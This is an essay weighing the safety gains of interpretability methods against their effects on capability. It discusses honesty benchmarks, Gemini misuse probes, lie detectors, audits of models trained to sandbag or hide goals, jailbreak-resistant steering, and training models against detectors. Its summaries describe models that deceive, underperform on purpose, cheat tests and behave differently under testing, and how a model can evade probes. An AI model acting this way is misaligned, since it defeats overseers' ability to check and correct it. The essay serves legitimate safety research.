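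The 2024 data are consistent with his argument. Among base models, the capability score had a 96.5% correlation with training compute. This link matters less for detecting safetywashing than for understanding what models can do, because Ren and colleagues wanted to catch developers that train a larger model and advertise it as safer. But a high correlation between a safety score and the capability score may not show whether the safety score depends on reasoning, knowledge or simply size.

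### Separating honesty from accuracy

Some researchers have designed benchmarks that exclude capability from the start. MASK, which several of the same researchers built in 2025, does this for honesty. Its 1,500 examples put a model under pressure to make a false statement about a fact, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. MASK also asks the model about the same fact three times in neutral terms, sometimes with further questions to check that its answers are consistent. A language model converts the replies into a form that a program can compare. The statement made under pressure counts as a lie if it contradicts the neutral answers, and the model counts as inaccurate if those answers contradict the facts. A model that is sincerely wrong therefore loses no points for honesty.

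Across 27 models, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues found that training compute had an 87.3% correlation with accuracy and a −59.9% correlation with honesty. A benchmark that mixed the two, as TruthfulQA largely does, could have shown steady progress while larger models lied more under pressure.

The negative figure may exaggerate how much less honest the larger models were. When a model's neutral answers are inconsistent, the researchers conclude that it has no clear belief and don't count its statement as a lie. Larger models answer consistently more often, so more of their statements can count as lies, while a small model can score well on honesty partly because it has fewer clear beliefs to contradict.

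The team also used MASK to test a method from interpretability research. They trained small additions to two Llama 2 models that moved the models' activations toward those produced by instructions to be honest. This raised the honesty score by 6.6% on the 7-billion-parameter model and 13.1% on the 13-billion-parameter one. A one-sentence instruction to be honest raised it by 12.2% and 8.8% respectively, so the interpretability method did better than the instruction only on the larger model.

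## Methods that read a finished model

In 2022, Hendrycks and his co-author dismissed the effect of transparency research on capabilities because its insights had not helped anyone work out how to improve a model. This verdict depended partly on their definition of transparency research, which excluded studies of scaling laws. Those studies describe how performance improves as developers add data and computing power, so they also help people understand models, and the pair acknowledged that they may have capability externalities. They were also unimpressed by the field's contribution to safety, because researchers had not met goals they had set themselves, such as finding a function that another person had planted in a model.

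The following year, other safety researchers ranked kinds of interpretability research by risk. They considered basic insights into how networks work the riskiest, because these can change how people design or train models. They ranked detection methods such as probing lower, and reports of additional circuits lowest.

Both verdicts were mostly predictions, since there was little to measure at the time. Fixed-model methods can be expected to do well because they don't change the weights. Any capability gain requires a second step, in which people use the output to change the model or build a better one, and that step differs from method to method.

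| Method | Output | How it could raise capability |
|---|---|---|
| Probing | A score for an answer or action | Choosing the best of several answers, or drawing out knowledge the model doesn't use |
| Circuit tracing | A map of what contributed to one output | Finding out why a calculation goes wrong |
| Sparse autoencoders | A list of active features | Noticing that a model has learned the wrong pattern |
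| Auditing | A description of a hidden fault | Repairing the fault or the training data behind it |

Hendrycks and his co-author were particularly worried that a lie detector might reveal that a model has hidden knowledge, and that a developer could then look for ways to get more advanced behavior out of the model. They thought that methods aimed at a model's concept of truth, instead of its knowledge, might avoid the problem. It is debatable whether making hidden knowledge usable counts as capability uplift. The knowledge was already in the weights, but a developer who can use it has a better product.

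### Probes that watch for misuse

Google uses probes in the public versions of Gemini. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind them, which dealt with requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read activations that the model already computes while processing a prompt. The black-box alternative, having a second language model judge every prompt, could double the running cost if the second model is about as capable as the first.

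The team tested many designs on prompts unlike those used in training. These are the results for a simple linear probe, the probe the team selected for further experiments, and Gemini 2.5 Flash acting as the judge:

| | Linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary coding prompts | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Short attacks missed | 13.69% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
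| Attacks inside very long prompts missed | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Attacks spread over several turns missed | 63.32% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 47.56% | 42.46% | 20.65% |
| Weighted error | 6.18% | 2.64% | 2.04% |

The linear probe fails on long prompts because it averages its score over every token. A 20-token request for an attack is one part in 45,000 of a 900,000-token prompt, so it hardly moves the average. The selected probe averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average.

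The weighted error understates the gap between the two better classifiers on some attacks. It counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack, because nearly all users are innocent. On a million ordinary coding prompts, the selected probe would raise about 7,000 false alarms and Gemini 2.5 Flash about 3,000.

The probe's big advantage is that it costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. It also works well as a filter. When Kramár and colleagues let the probe decide the clear cases and sent the other 8% to Flash, the error was lower than with either alone, although the margins of uncertainty are wide.

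The probe's safety uplift depends on what Google would have done without it. If Google would have run Flash on every prompt, using the probe alone makes detection slightly worse and saves a lot of computing power, some of which could go into larger models. If Google would have found Flash too expensive to run and done no monitoring, the probe adds a good deal of safety and saves no computing power. The uplift ratio is zero or slightly negative in the first case and very high in the second.

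### Lies that a model learned in training

A detector of deception is harder to test, because the testers need to know what the model believes. A model trained to say that the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may repeat the sentence by reflex, and it isn't lying in either case. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to hide something, and found limited evidence that most of these models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about.

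Cooney, Africa and Irving, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, therefore trained 13 models of their own and kept only the answers in which the model's written reasoning showed the hidden belief. One of the models believes that its user is a woman. It chooses the feminine forms when the user asks for a French translation of a sentence about going to the bakery, but answers no when asked whether it knows the user's gender.

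The team tried two probes on these models. The Apollo probe reads activations from the reply itself, and the other reads them while the model answers a follow-up question about whether it lied. A third detector looks for a pattern in the probabilities of the model's answers to 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions after the reply, and does not use activations. The team measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing gives 50%.

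When the experimenters instructed ordinary models to lie, the three detectors had median scores of 81 to 85%. On the models trained to lie, the Apollo probe fell to 52%, the follow-up probe to 65% and the unrelated questions to 50%. A language model that read the written reasoning did best, at 82%, but the comparison favors it because the team had selected lies that were visible in the reasoning.

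The Apollo probe still carried some signal, with an AUROC of 75%. But its alarm threshold, which the researchers had set using ordinary text, no longer separated lies from honest answers. A deployed monitor needs a threshold, so the 52% is closer to what a developer would experience.

Four months later, Hollinsworth and colleagues got better results from the same family of models, using far more training data and probes that read many layers and tokens at once. They tested eight models with secret goals, seven of which came from Cooney, Africa and Irving. The AUROC was above 90% for five of the eight, 81% and 83% for the two that conceal the user's gender, and 63% for one that deliberately does badly at mathematics. AUROC measures ranking and does not depend on a threshold, so these figures are not directly comparable with balanced accuracy. Like the earlier median, they are also weak evidence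 of uplift, because the simple check of the model's own answer did about as well.

Hollinsworth and colleagues trained the eighth model themselves, to recommend a fictional cloud company to business customers and deny doing so. The probe caught 94% of the model's false denials to business customers, with a false-alarm rate of 2%, but only 2% of its false denials to free-tier customers. The researchers suggest that the model plays a different character for free users, one that in some sense does not believe it has the goal. An auditor who never triggers the harmful character could therefore find nothing wrong with a dangerous model.

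These detectors do well under the minimal-externality rule, but their uplift ratio is hard to establish, mainly because their safety gain over simpler alternatives varies so much between tests.

### Searching for planted behavior

Finding something that another person has planted in a model is now a standard exercise, though the field had missed that goal in 2022. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, two of which were made to perform below their ability on certain tests. A second team had 160 person-hours to identify those two. It classified one of the five models correctly, missing one of the underperforming models and wrongly flagging all three normal ones.

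Black-box methods did badly because the two models had learned to imitate a weaker model. Probes for deception did better and correctly flagged one of them. But the probes also reacted to harmless habits that the first team had added as decoys, such as double negatives, and the auditors struggled to tell which readings to trust. In a second phase, the auditors could also train the models, and they got two of the five right. One correct worked example was enough to restore full performance in both underperforming models, though it sometimes also improved models that weren't underperforming.

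A successful audit of this kind shows the developer that its model is more capable than it thought. Under a strict reading of the rule, this is a capability gain, but it would be strange to object to it, because a developer needs to know what its model can do to judge how dangerous it is.

The result came from five models and one team of auditors, so it could easily have been different. For *AuditBench*, a larger study, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering every user or favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the behavior. It succeeded if any guess was right.

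The agent succeeded in 35.5% of its investigations with ordinary chat alone and 58.0% with the best black-box tool. That tool had another language model write varied text fragments for the target to continue outside the usual chat format, where a model may reveal more. Two similar tools reached 53.2% and 51.6%.

None of the five tools that use the model's internals did as well. They included sparse autoencoders, two kinds of steering, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. On the models easiest to audit, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the models trained hardest not to confess, they lowered it by almost four percentage points. One kind of steering, meant to make the model more honest, cut the overall rate to 22.3%, because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have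 and the agent wasted time on them.

Sparse autoencoders made little difference overall, but they did help the agent with one of the models that argued against regulating AI whenever a specific law came up. With chat alone, the agent noticed this behavior in one of 16 attempts. With a list of active features, several of them related to regulation and criticism of government, it noticed in eight. That is a large safety uplift over chat alone, but the agent did better with other tools, succeeding in 14 attempts with activation oracles and in 15 with each of two of the black-box tools.

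In another case, the agent failed even though the features were informative. The target had learned to cheat on impossible programming tasks by writing code that passed only the given tests. The autoencoder produced features about the format of programming competitions, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and never looked for the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues think more capable agents may make better use of such clues.

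The results fit an earlier and smaller comparison. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a secret, such as a particular word, without revealing it. Reading the models' internals, including with sparse autoencoders, consistently helped an auditor guess the secret. But a cruder method worked better, in which the researchers wrote the opening of the model's reply, something like "My secret is:", and let the model continue.

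Sparse autoencoders and audits have almost no direct effect on capability, and much of their measured safety uplift is also close to zero compared with the best black-box method. The ratio of the two is therefore too unstable to be useful, and the net value of sparse autoencoders in these audits is probably small, whether positive or negative.

### From a reading to a repair

Christopher Potts, a professor at Stanford, had a similar impression of the whole field. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), he listed several cases in which interpretability had improved models but could not name a clear safety success. His example of a safety problem was a version of GPT-4o that was extremely flattering to its users. As far as the public knows, people noticed the problem from the model's behavior and fixed it by changing its training and instructions, without analyzing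 its circuits or activations.

Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 comes closer to a success. The auditors used a tool that Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One language model turns an activation into a short text, and a second tries to reconstruct the activation from that text alone. The two are trained together to make the reconstruction accurate, which pushes the first to put as much of the activation's content as possible into words.

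An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The explanations suggested that the model was focused heavily on the user not being a native English speaker, well before it wrote anything in the other language. The researchers suspected faulty training data and found examples where someone had translated the questions into English but left the answers in the original language.

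This is a clear example of the second step. A method that changed no weights led people to a fault in the training data, and a model without that fault is more useful. The repair is hard to call a safety gain, except in the general sense that developers should know why their models behave oddly.

Another case from the audit has more to do with honesty, and it also offers a use for circuit tracing. A user asked for a sum whose answer is 491 and told the model to use a calculation tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. According to the explanations, it had worked out the answer in advance and relied on that.

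To check, the team drew an attribution graph, which estimates how much each feature contributed to a particular output. In the graph, features for a number ending in 91 outweighed those for a number ending in 92. The explanations mentioned deception only when the model gave its answer, so the team concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. An engineer could use the same graph to make tool use more reliable, an ordinary capability improvement.

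The tool can also show when a model suspects it is in a test. Anthropic reports signs of this in 16% of tests for destructive behavior while coding, although the model never said so, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. This matters for safety because a model may behave better when it recognizes a test. The same signs appeared on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular measure of coding ability, so a developer could also use them to examine capability scores.

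The explanations usually get the subject right but are often wrong in their details. For example, they may attribute a quotation to a text that doesn't contain it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trust claims more when they recur over several tokens, and confirm important ones by other means. Anthropic found that activation oracles can uncover secrets a model acquired in training. But *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* describes comparable problems with them, including vague answers, made-up claims stated with confidence, and apparent successes in which the oracle only paraphrased the text near the activation.

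### Whether larger models are easier to read

Cooney and colleagues measured the capabilities correlation for lie detectors, which was missing in 2024. They told 31 models, ranging from 2 billion to a trillion parameters, to lie about trivia the models knew, and compared each detector's accuracy with the models' scores on a general capability index.

The four detectors' accuracy at catching instructed lies had correlations of 41 to 71% with model capability. All four are above the 40% that Ren and colleagues treated as low, and the highest is about as strong as the average correlation between two capability benchmarks. The lowest is imprecise because it comes from only 31 models, and the true value could be below 10% or above 60%. Still, the detectors' accuracy clearly tends to rise as models improve.

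Cooney and colleagues suggest that capable models have a more accessible internal record of whether they are being honest. If so, some of the improvement in detecting dishonesty will come by default as models become more capable, but it may not be enough. On GLM 5.1, the best detector that read a single layer and didn't use the written reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of 91% after extensive tuning. The team considers this too low to support a confident claim about what a model believes.

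Nobody has run the same test on models trained to lie, where the detectors did worst. Cooney and colleagues had only two closely related base models for that part of their study, so the correlation covers only the easier problem.

The trend is also less regular among the most capable models. In the sabotage tests by Hollinsworth and colleagues, four types of probe performed about equally well on most of the larger models. Better probe design mattered more on Kimi K3, one of the largest, where the simplest type had an AUROC of 89% and the two that read many tokens and layers had 98%. More training examples also continued to help, up to the full set of about 153,000.

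There is no such correlation to report for the auditing tools, because most of the evidence comes from one model, Llama 3.3 70B, which Taylor's and Sheshadri's teams both used. According to Cooney and colleagues, this model has little insight into its own behavior, and one public index ranks it below a newer model with 2 billion parameters. Tools that depend on such insight might work better on a current model.

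Anthropic's explanations come from three models of different ability. The version for Opus 4.6, the most capable, was the most informative on four of five tests, even though it reconstructed activations less accurately than the others. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn against treating this as a comparison of scale, since the amount of training differed. The model that writes the explanations also starts as a copy of the model under study, so a more capable model gets a more capable explainer. A correlation between capability and informativeness therefore would not show whether the activations were easier to read or the explainer was better at guessing.

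Older evidence from vision models suggests the opposite. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) used experiments with people to measure how understandable nine networks were. Larger networks and larger training sets made no difference, and the newest designs seemed less understandable than older ones. Ordinary progress in capability does not improve this kind of interpretability, so work on it passes the correlation test.

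Model size is no longer much of a practical obstacle. The interpretability company Goodfire says it ran its core techniques on a trillion-parameter model in a single night, whereas a well-known 2023 study used a network with one layer and 512 neurons. But running a technique on a larger model doesn't necessarily reveal more. To find out whether circuit tracing does, researchers would have to compare how much of the behavior of many models the traced circuits explain, and how often those explanations correctly predict what a model does next.

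## Methods that change a model or its training

Some methods change the model or its training, so researchers can measure their effect on capability by running the same benchmarks before and after the change. In principle, this makes them easier to judge than probes and audits, which leave the model unchanged, but not every study reports effects on both safety and capability.

### Steering

Researchers can steer a model using a direction in its activations that corresponds to some trait. They usually compute this direction by taking the model's average activations when it shows the trait and subtracting its average activations when it does not. Adding the direction to the activations while the model writes strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait.

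*The Assistant Axis* (2026) applies this to the helpful character that developers train chat models to play. The researchers recorded the activations of three open models answering as themselves and in 275 other roles, such as hermit or ghost. The difference between the average activations in the two cases gives a direction that points toward the assistant. Some jailbreaks push a model away from the assistant, for instance by telling it to speak as an extremist. These jailbreaks produced harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, depending on the model, compared with at most 4.5% for the same kinds of question without a jailbreak.

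The team's defense acts only when a model has drifted too far from the assistant:

h ← h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation at one layer, v is the assistant direction (with length 1), h·v is how far h lies along v, and τ is a threshold. If τ is 5 and h·v is 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If h·v is 3, the formula adds 2v, which raises h·v to the threshold.

On two models, this reduced harmful responses to the jailbreaks by nearly 60% with no loss on four benchmarks of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. With that reduction, a jailbreak that used to work 65% of the time would still work about 26% of the time. The researchers chose the layers and the threshold using these same tests, so new tests might show a smaller benefit or some loss.

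This kind of steering passes the minimal-externality rule. It changes capability too little for a ratio to be useful, so its net value is roughly the safety gain. But the study measured that gain against a model with no added defense. A developer that already blocks most jailbreaks by other means would benefit less.

Steering can also make a model better at mathematics. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) compared base models with the reasoning models made from them. They used small sparse autoencoders to sort a reasoning model's sentences into 5 to 15 kinds of step, and for each kind they trained a direction that leads the base model to take that step. As the base model wrote solutions, they steered it wherever the reasoning model would have chosen a different next token, using the autoencoder to select the kind of step.

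These are the percentages of correct answers for one 32-billion-parameter base model, paired with two reasoning models. One reasoning model learned by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), and the other by imitating a stronger model. GSM8K contains school-level word problems, and MATH500 is harder.

| Test | How the reasoning model learned | Base | Steered base | Reasoning model |
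|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Reinforcement learning | 69.5 | 95.5 | 97.2 |
| MATH500 | Reinforcement learning | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 |
| GSM8K | Imitation | 69.4 | 78.4 | 97.6 |
| MATH500 | Imitation | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 |

Across all the models, steering closed about 76% of the gap for reinforcement learning and 11% for imitation. Steering with random directions instead of the trained ones made the models perform worse than the base models.

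The immediate capability uplift is about zero, despite a gain of 26 points on GSM8K, because the reasoning model has to run alongside the base model to decide when to steer, and anyone who has the reasoning model can get a better score by using it alone. The explanation that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use skills it already has could have a longer-term effect. Venhoff and colleagues hope it will help people develop reasoning models more efficiently. They evaluated only mathematics, so there is no safety gain to compare with the capability gain.

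Some reasoning methods do not need a second model. According to *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026), steering a few reasoning-related features can raise accuracy without asking the model to write out its steps. In larger models, accuracy can improve nearly as much as it does with written reasoning, and the outputs are more efficient. The method breaks the rule because it improves both reasoning and efficiency. The directions in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) are harder to classify. They control how often a reasoning model backtracks and how much uncertainty it expresses, so a developer could use them to make a model more candid about its doubts or to help it solve more problems.

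### Model editing

Model editing changes the weights, so its effects last, whereas steering stops when the developer turns it off. Researchers usually find the layers a model relies on to recall a fact by disturbing their activations and checking whether the answer changes. They then rewrite weights in those layers so that the model gives a different answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, lists knowledge editing and erasing whole concepts among its safety applications.

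An edit's score depends on what it changes. Erasing a model's knowledge of how to make a virus more dangerous should make it less able to help with weapons and may also remove some ordinary biology knowledge, so this edit passes the rule. Replacing a former president's name with the current president's makes the model more accurate and does almost nothing for safety. One such correction has a negligible effect on general capability, but a cheap and reliable way to make thousands of them would save developers some retraining.

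An erasure's effects on safety and capability are easy to measure. A team can report the model's scores on questions about weapons and on general knowledge, before and after the edit. It should also retrain the model a little, because if the erased knowledge comes back, as the hidden abilities did in the sandbagging study by Taylor's team, the edit only hid it.

### Tracing behavior to training data

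The classical method of data attribution estimates how a finished model would differ if one example, z, had been missing from its training data. For any quantity f that depends smoothly on the model's weights,

change in f ≈ (1/n) × ∇f · H⁻¹∇L(z)

where n is the number of training examples and L(z) is the model's error on z. The symbol ∇ stands for a gradient, a list of how fast a quantity changes as each weight changes. H is a matrix that describes how the average error curves around the current weights.

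The formula works for any f, so the same method has one use that passes the rule and another that breaks it. The first is to reduce flattery. If f is the probability that the model flatters a user who is plainly wrong, a developer can delete the examples whose removal would lower f the most. The second is to make training more efficient. If f is the model's error on a mathematics test, the examples whose removal would raise f the most are the valuable ones, and a developer could save money by training mainly on those. If a tenth of the data gave the same score for a tenth of the compute, the compute-equivalent gain for that phase of training would be 10.

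Nobody can calculate H exactly for a large model, because a model with 8 billion weights has an H with 64 billion billion entries. Barez and colleagues review approaches that need less computation, including retraining on different subsets of the data, using records from the training run, and searching the data for passages that match the output word for word.

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) use an even simpler method for Steerling-8B, a language model from Guide Labs. They retrieve the training texts whose internal representations are most similar to those of a given output. They describe this as a stand-in for influence, not a causal account. A text can cover the same subject as an answer without having caused it, so deleting the retrieved texts may not fix a faulty answer.

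The safety benefits of attribution are still mostly hypothetical. Goodfire's *On optimism for interpretability* notes that before OpenAI released the version of GPT-4o that flattered its users, expert testers had felt something was "off". With better tools, OpenAI might have found the cause in time. Anthropic did trace Claude Opus 4.6's wrong-language answers to faulty data, but this did little for safety.

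Deleting a training example is also crude, because the example may teach something useful as well as something harmful. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* describes a text in which a model does arithmetic while talking like a pirate. Training on many such texts improves the model's arithmetic but also makes it talk like a pirate all the time. The company compares the gradient from the text with the directions of a sparse autoencoder's features to see which features the text would strengthen. In principle, a developer could then keep the improvement in arithmetic without the pirate talk. Removing the pirate direction from the gradient fails, because the model still learns the habit another way, but Goodfire reports that other algorithms work.

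Goodfire expects this approach to let models learn from fewer examples and to help align the training process. Learning from fewer examples makes training more efficient, so a tool that worked as intended would break the rule however much it helped with alignment. Developers could use it to make a model safer by rejecting a tendency to deceive, or to save training effort by rejecting an irrelevant turn of phrase, so its ratio would depend on which lessons they chose to reject.

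### Rewards from inside the model

Reinforcement learning requires a score for each of the model's attempts. Checking a sum is cheap, but checking every claim in a long essay is expensive. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used probes to provide the scores. They work at Goodfire, and their target was hallucinations, which are false claims that a model makes up. The procedure had four steps:

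1. Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, wrote long answers to factual questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro checked the claims with web searches, and the team trained probes on Gemma's activations to predict the results.
2. When the probes flagged a claim in a new answer, Gemma had to decide whether to maintain, retract or correct it.
3. Two other probes scored the retractions and corrections. During training, they read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processed the text.
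4. Reinforcement learning made high-scoring responses more likely.

The full system reduced hallucinations by 58%. It combines the training with live probes, corrections inserted into the text, and a choice among 32 attempts at each correction. The trained model alone hallucinated 10% less than the original. The original model, with the probes attached and its own corrections inserted, hallucinated roughly 31% less, so much of the benefit did not depend on the training.

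Prasad and colleagues also ran ten standard benchmarks on the trained model without the probes, so the 10% is the right safety figure to compare with them. The average score changed by −0.02 points. The uplift ratio, in percent of hallucinations removed per benchmark point, is therefore 10/(−0.02), or −500. Its sign depends on MMLU alone, where the model lost 2 points. The other nine scores rose by an average of 0.2 points, which gives a ratio of +50. The net value depends much less on MMLU. If one benchmark point offsets a 10% reduction in hallucinations, the net value is 10.2 with MMLU and 8 without it. The method comes close to satisfying the rule, and its net value is positive unless capability gains are extremely harmful.

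It is less clear that the whole 58% is a safety gain. In the full system, the probes detected 56% of the hallucinations. Of those, the model corrected 22%, retracted 36% and mishandled 42%. Under Hendrycks and Mazeika's division of truthfulness, a retraction mostly concerns calibration or honesty, but a successful correction makes the model's answers more accurate, which is a general capability.

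The method's low price may give it a wider effect on capability. The team spent about $3,818 on scoring the first 300 training steps, and estimates that Gemini with web search would have cost $344,064. A ninetyfold saving is attractive for anything that is expensive to check. Prasad and colleagues suggest using the method to reduce flattery and to shorten code and reasoning without hurting performance. *Right Makes Might* (2026) already uses internal signals to improve reasoning. It rewards a model's correct attempts for having similar activations at a particular point, and contrasts this with an earlier method that used activations to separate safe from unsafe reasoning.

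### Training against a detector

Many safety researchers object to using detectors in this way. *Goodfire and training on interpretability* summarizes the worry that when a developer penalizes the bad thoughts a detector finds, the model learns to have the same thoughts where the detector can't find them. Training rewards whatever lowers the detector's score, and a model can lower it either by lying less or by representing its lies in a form the detector misses.

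Suppose a model tells 1,000 lies a month and a probe catches 90% of them, so 100 go undetected. After the developer trains the model against the probe, the model tells 900 lies a month and the probe catches half. Lying has fallen by a tenth, but undetected lies have risen from 100 to 450. The probe's alarms have halved, from 900 to 450, so a developer that estimated ΔS from them would record a large safety gain from a method that made its model more dangerous.

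Prasad and colleagues reduce this risk by running the reward probes on the frozen copy. The model in training can change that copy's activations only by writing different text. It could still learn to write false text that the probe misses, but Gemini's separate fact checks confirmed that hallucinations had fallen. The reward probes also worked about as well on the trained model's activations as on the frozen copy's. The researchers acknowledge that longer training might give a different result. They evaluated the model with nearly the same system of prompts and searches that they used to label the probes' training data, so the evaluation and the labels could share some errors.

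*In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* accepts the objection to using the straightforward version of this training on language models but supports further research. Its author thinks the human brain does something similar, because merely believing that a distant friend is suffering can trigger the brain's reward system.

Developers also need some tools that training has not affected, so that they can check the finished model. Goodfire proposes using tools that need fewer resources during training and keeping more resource-intensive ones for the final test. It acknowledges that if all the tools rely on the same assumption about how models represent concepts, a model that learns to violate that assumption could evade all of them. Estimates of the safety uplift from training on internal signals should therefore account for any loss in the accuracy of other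 detectors, which a team can measure by testing them on the model before and after this training.

### Architectures that people can read

Developers can build a model that is easier to understand instead of interpreting a finished one. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, keeping about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which a person may be able to follow.

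The team tested the models on 20 simple tasks in the programming language Python, such as closing a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they removed parts of the network until they had the smallest circuit that could still do it. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. The circuit for quotation marks had 12 components and 9 connections.

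Understanding a circuit also helped the researchers predict failures. They found that one model judged how deeply a list was nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over the whole text. They correctly predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and mislead the model. Long lists also misled ordinary models of similar ability. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that people can explain a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights individually, which is not true of ordinary models.

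Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as ordinary models of comparable capability. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a developer that switched to sparse models would fall two to three years behind. Gao and colleagues think such models are unlikely ever to reach the frontier.

This fits a 2023 observation by Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, that interpretability tools often trade off with capability. In most existing examples, he wrote, the more interpretable models were less capable, with model editing tools and some architectures as exceptions. He thought that publishing the work may be especially important where the tradeoff holds. Potts rejects the idea that quality and interpretability inherently conflict, and says the best interpretability techniques tend to be those that can directly improve models, which are the ones to avoid under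 the minimal-externality rule.

Newer work supports Casper only in part. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models often lose accuracy if they must base every prediction on a fixed list of human concepts, because the list leaves out useful information. Hybrid designs recover some of the accuracy by adding a second channel for information the concepts miss.

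Steerling-8B is a hybrid of this kind. Just before its output, it expresses its internal state as a sum of about 33,000 labeled concepts, a larger set of concepts learned without labels, and a remainder. Madsen and colleagues can therefore calculate exactly how much each concept contributed to an output. They trained smaller models with and without this component over a thousandfold range of compute, and found that the component's effect on performance was small and did not grow with compute. The full model comes within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much compute.

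That comparison does not isolate how much interpretability reduces performance, since the other models also had more training. The direct comparison does, but only at smaller sizes. On average, concepts account for about 88% of the total size of the contributions to a prediction, but this includes the discovered concepts, which have no human label. The component also sits at the end of a fairly ordinary network, so it shows which concepts led to a word but not how the earlier layers arrived at them. Steerling is therefore good evidence against the claim that readable models must always be much less capable. It is weaker evidence about models whose whole computation a person can follow, and for those the sparse models still support Casper's view.

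Madsen and colleagues also report that all four of their interpretability measures improve with compute. This leaves the measures open to safetywashing, so a fair test of a new design has to hold capability fixed, as Gao's team did.

### Safe designs that nobody uses

Like adversarial training, a design that makes models 100 times more expensive passes the minimal-externality rule but may go unused. Its safety benefit depends on how many developers adopt it. Suppose one architecture would provide 50 units of safety if every developer used it, but only one in 1,000 does. Another would provide 5 units at full adoption and makes models slightly more capable, and half of developers use it. If the benefit is proportional to use, the first yields 0.05 units and the second 2.5, but only the first passes the minimal-externality rule.

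Inefficiency matters less if the readable model is used for research and not as a product. Gao and colleagues suggest building sparse models up to the capability of GPT-3, hoping that the circuits they find also exist in stronger models. They have also trained small sparse models together with ordinary ones, with connections that translate the activations of one into those of the other. When they changed the sparse model's internal record of which quotation mark had opened a piece of text, and translated the change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to close the text with the other mark. They propose doing the same for a narrow but important behavior, such as deception. The developer would then need the less efficient sparse model only for that behavior and could use the ordinary model for everything else.

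## Findings about how neural networks work

A probe or a steering direction works on one particular model. A discovery about how neural networks work in general can help people design models that do not exist yet, so its effects are larger and harder to trace. In early 2023, two safety researchers who were considering whether to publish such discoveries described three routes by which interpretability can raise capability:

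- An insight improves models directly.
- A finding gives someone else the idea for a better design.
- A tool speeds up development, for instance by showing an engineer whether a network has learned a particular concept.

They knew of no case in which an attempt to make a network more interpretable had also made it more capable. *In-Context Language Learning* (2024) comes close to an example of the direct route. In that paper, researchers studied how models learn simple formal languages from examples in a prompt, then used what they learned to build "n-gram heads" into several kinds of network. This improved perplexity on ordinary text by up to 6.7%.

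As an example of interpretability used as a tool, Potts cites 2013 work in which Zeiler and Fergus invented a method for tracing an image classifier's decisions and used it to find a classifier that beat the existing ones. The explanations that exposed faulty training data in Claude Opus 4.6 are a similar example. The best-documented example of a finding that inspired someone else's design is the discovery of induction heads, which led to H3.

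### How an induction head works

An induction head depends on an attention head in an earlier layer, which copies information about each token into the next one. The induction head can then search for a token whose predecessor matches the current token. In "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", the word "sat" carries information about "cat". When the model reaches the second "cat", the induction head finds "sat" and makes the model more likely to predict it next. This process doesn't depend on what the words mean, so Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads by giving models repeated sequences of random tokens.

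"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" reports a study of 34 Transformers over the course of training. Induction heads form during a short period early in training, when the models also acquire most of their in-context learning ability. When the researchers changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the timing of the ability shifted too. Removing the heads from small models greatly reduced in-context learning. The evidence for large models was mostly correlational, and the researchers called their case "preliminary and indirect".

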